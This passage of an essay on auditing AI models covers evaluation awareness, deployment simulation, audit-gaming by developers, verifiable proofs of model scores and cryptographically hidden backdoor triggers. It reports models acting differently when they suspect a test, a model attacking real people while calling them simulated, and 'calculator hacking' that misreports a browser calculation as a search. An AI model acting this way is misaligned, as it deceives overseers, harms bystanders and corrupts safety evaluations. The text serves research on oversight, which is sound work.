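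The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. These models' guesses about what the evaluator wanted seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested.

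Anthropic has tried to measure the same link using tools that read a model's internal activity. An investigator uses these tools during an audit, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the size of the effect on behaviour nor its direction. This gap is serious because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test makes the results too optimistic, while one that becomes more reckless makes them too pessimistic.

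A model's stated belief can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

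### Testing on conversations from real users

The most promising way to make tests look like ordinary use is to build them from ordinary use. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation:

1. The developer takes a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps everything up to each message.
2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old one.
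3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds.
4. After the release, the developer repeats the count on real conversations and compares it with the forecast.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, against 5.38% of the real ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of them and discussed oversight in 0.076%. The small difference between the two labelling rates means the detector's advantage fell from about 0.94 to less than 0.003. A model that misbehaved whenever the detector found no test would also misbehave in about 95% of simulated conversations, and the developer would almost certainly notice.

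This result covers one detector, which Williams and colleagues had asked to identify tests in general. A detector built to separate simulated conversations from real ones might do better. The researchers tested this more directly with coding agents, where the simulator must also invent tool responses. They gave a detector a real ending and a simulated one and asked it which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. But the researchers had refined the simulator against this type of detector over eight rounds, so a new kind of detector might still succeed.

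Across several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but it did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

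OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replayed conversations also predate the release, so a model that misbehaved only when a user mentioned a later event would pass, however large the sample.

Privacy limits who can use the method and which conversations it covers. OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to improve models with their data, and it removed identifying information first. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining conversations, and people with something sensitive to ask may be especially likely to be left out.

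Outside auditors can't see even that slice. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. But anyone can train on a public collection, so it could lose its value, just as a public benchmark can.

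A developer could make the private version easier to check by committing to each day's eligible conversations and using a later beacon value to select which ones to replay. That would prevent the developer from picking easy conversations. Users given receipts could also confirm that their own conversation was on the list, though not that every other entry was real.

### An owner who knows the audit set

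Realistic prompts can't hide a test if the model's owner knows who is sending them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. An AI company could likewise recognise an auditor's account and apply its full safeguards only to that account, or change the model once the auditor has finished.

A beacon keeps the audit set secret until the draw. The company then learns the prompts by answering them. It can later deploy a different model that gives the same answers to those prompts, and anyone who repeats the audit will find nothing wrong.

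Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang formalised this problem in 2022, for audits that check whether a model treats two groups equally. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. An auditor who knows what kind of model to expect can achieve this by choosing questions carefully. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a secret cut-off, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. By halving the range each time, an auditor can find the cut-off with ten questions, and the lender can't move it without contradicting one of the answers. Ten random questions would typically leave the lender well over a hundred cut-offs to choose from.

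That advantage disappears for more flexible models. Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling. Their experiments also found that models with more capacity are harder to audit robustly. Large language models are close to the worst case because they can memorise so much. If a model passes 100 prompts from a pool of 1,000, the company could replace it with one that repeats those 100 answers and fails on the other 900. The failure rate for the whole pool could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

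The result of a random sample therefore covers only the model that was tested, as do the certificates of Couteau and colleagues. Auditors can either keep testing at unannounced times, through accounts that look like those of ordinary users, or find a way to ensure that the company keeps using the model they tested.

### Committing to the weights and proving the scores

An auditor can hold the company to one model by requiring it to publish a hash of the weights before the beacon value appears. The company must then show that those weights produced the test answers and also produce the answers users get.

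*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses short cryptographic proofs, each showing that weights with the published hash turn a given input into a given output. A proof reveals the general type of model but not the weights. The company bundles the proofs for a whole test, and anyone can check them and work out the score.

A user who later receives a suspicious answer can challenge the company to prove that the same weights produced it. The company can return each answer immediately and supply any proof later, so users don't have to wait. It doesn't have to prove every answer. If it secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges would catch it about 95% of the time, provided it couldn't predict which requests people would challenge.

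The proofs are small and quick to check, but producing them takes a lot of computation. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the proofs for the entire test set take up less than 100 megabytes. In South and colleagues' system, a language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, although many computers can work on these in parallel, and the demonstration used a model designed to replicate GPT-2. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving one pass for each of 1,000 prompts would take more than ten days if the proofs ran one after another, and the largest models are far bigger. An enclave of the kind used in double-blind tests can check the hash with much less computation, but then everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

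The proofs use rounded numbers, so they confirm an answer only to within some margin. They cover the network itself, so a company could still change a filter or hidden instruction outside it unless the commitment includes those too. The company also has to see the prompts to produce the proofs, whereas an enclave can hide the prompts from it.

Even without these gaps, the proofs would show only that a particular model produced the scores. If that model behaved well because it recognised the test, its scores would be misleadingly good even though the proofs were valid.

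### Triggers that no sample will find

A model that misbehaves only for people who know a secret can pass tests without recognising them. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that whoever trains a classifier can give it such a hidden trigger. Anyone with the secret key can then slightly alter any input to make the model give the answer they want. Someone without the key who queries both this model and a clean version has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two disagree, however many queries they can feasibly make.

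This rules out detecting the trigger by any feasible sampling of the model's behaviour, including random draws, red-team searches and replays of real conversations. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which is true exactly when one-way functions exist. Pseudorandom generators exist under the same condition, so the assumption that makes a short seed safe for drawing the test also makes it possible to hide a trigger from the test.

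The theorem shows that such triggers are possible, not that any company has planted one. Such a trigger would not arise by accident, because someone has to build it and keep the key. The theorem also does not settle whether a person who can inspect the weights would find it. In a second result, the same researchers hide a trigger even from people who have the weights and the training data, but the result covers only certain simple networks and needs different hardness assumptions. It also requires the trainer to control the random numbers used in training, so taking the seed from a beacon and verifying the training run would remove the opportunity to plant a trigger this way.

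Users can sometimes disable a trigger without finding it, as Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input, calculated modulo a prime. To get the answer for an input *x* that may contain a trigger, the user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

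Each question is completely random on its own, so nothing hidden in *x* reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if an attacker designed *x*.

The method requires the correct answers to have a certain structure, but it doesn't depend on how the model works. The 2024 results cover answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to functions built largely from a few strong frequencies. Nobody knows of a similar structure in the safe answers to red-team prompts. Nor does anyone know how to split a written request into two random ones and combine the replies into an answer to the original.
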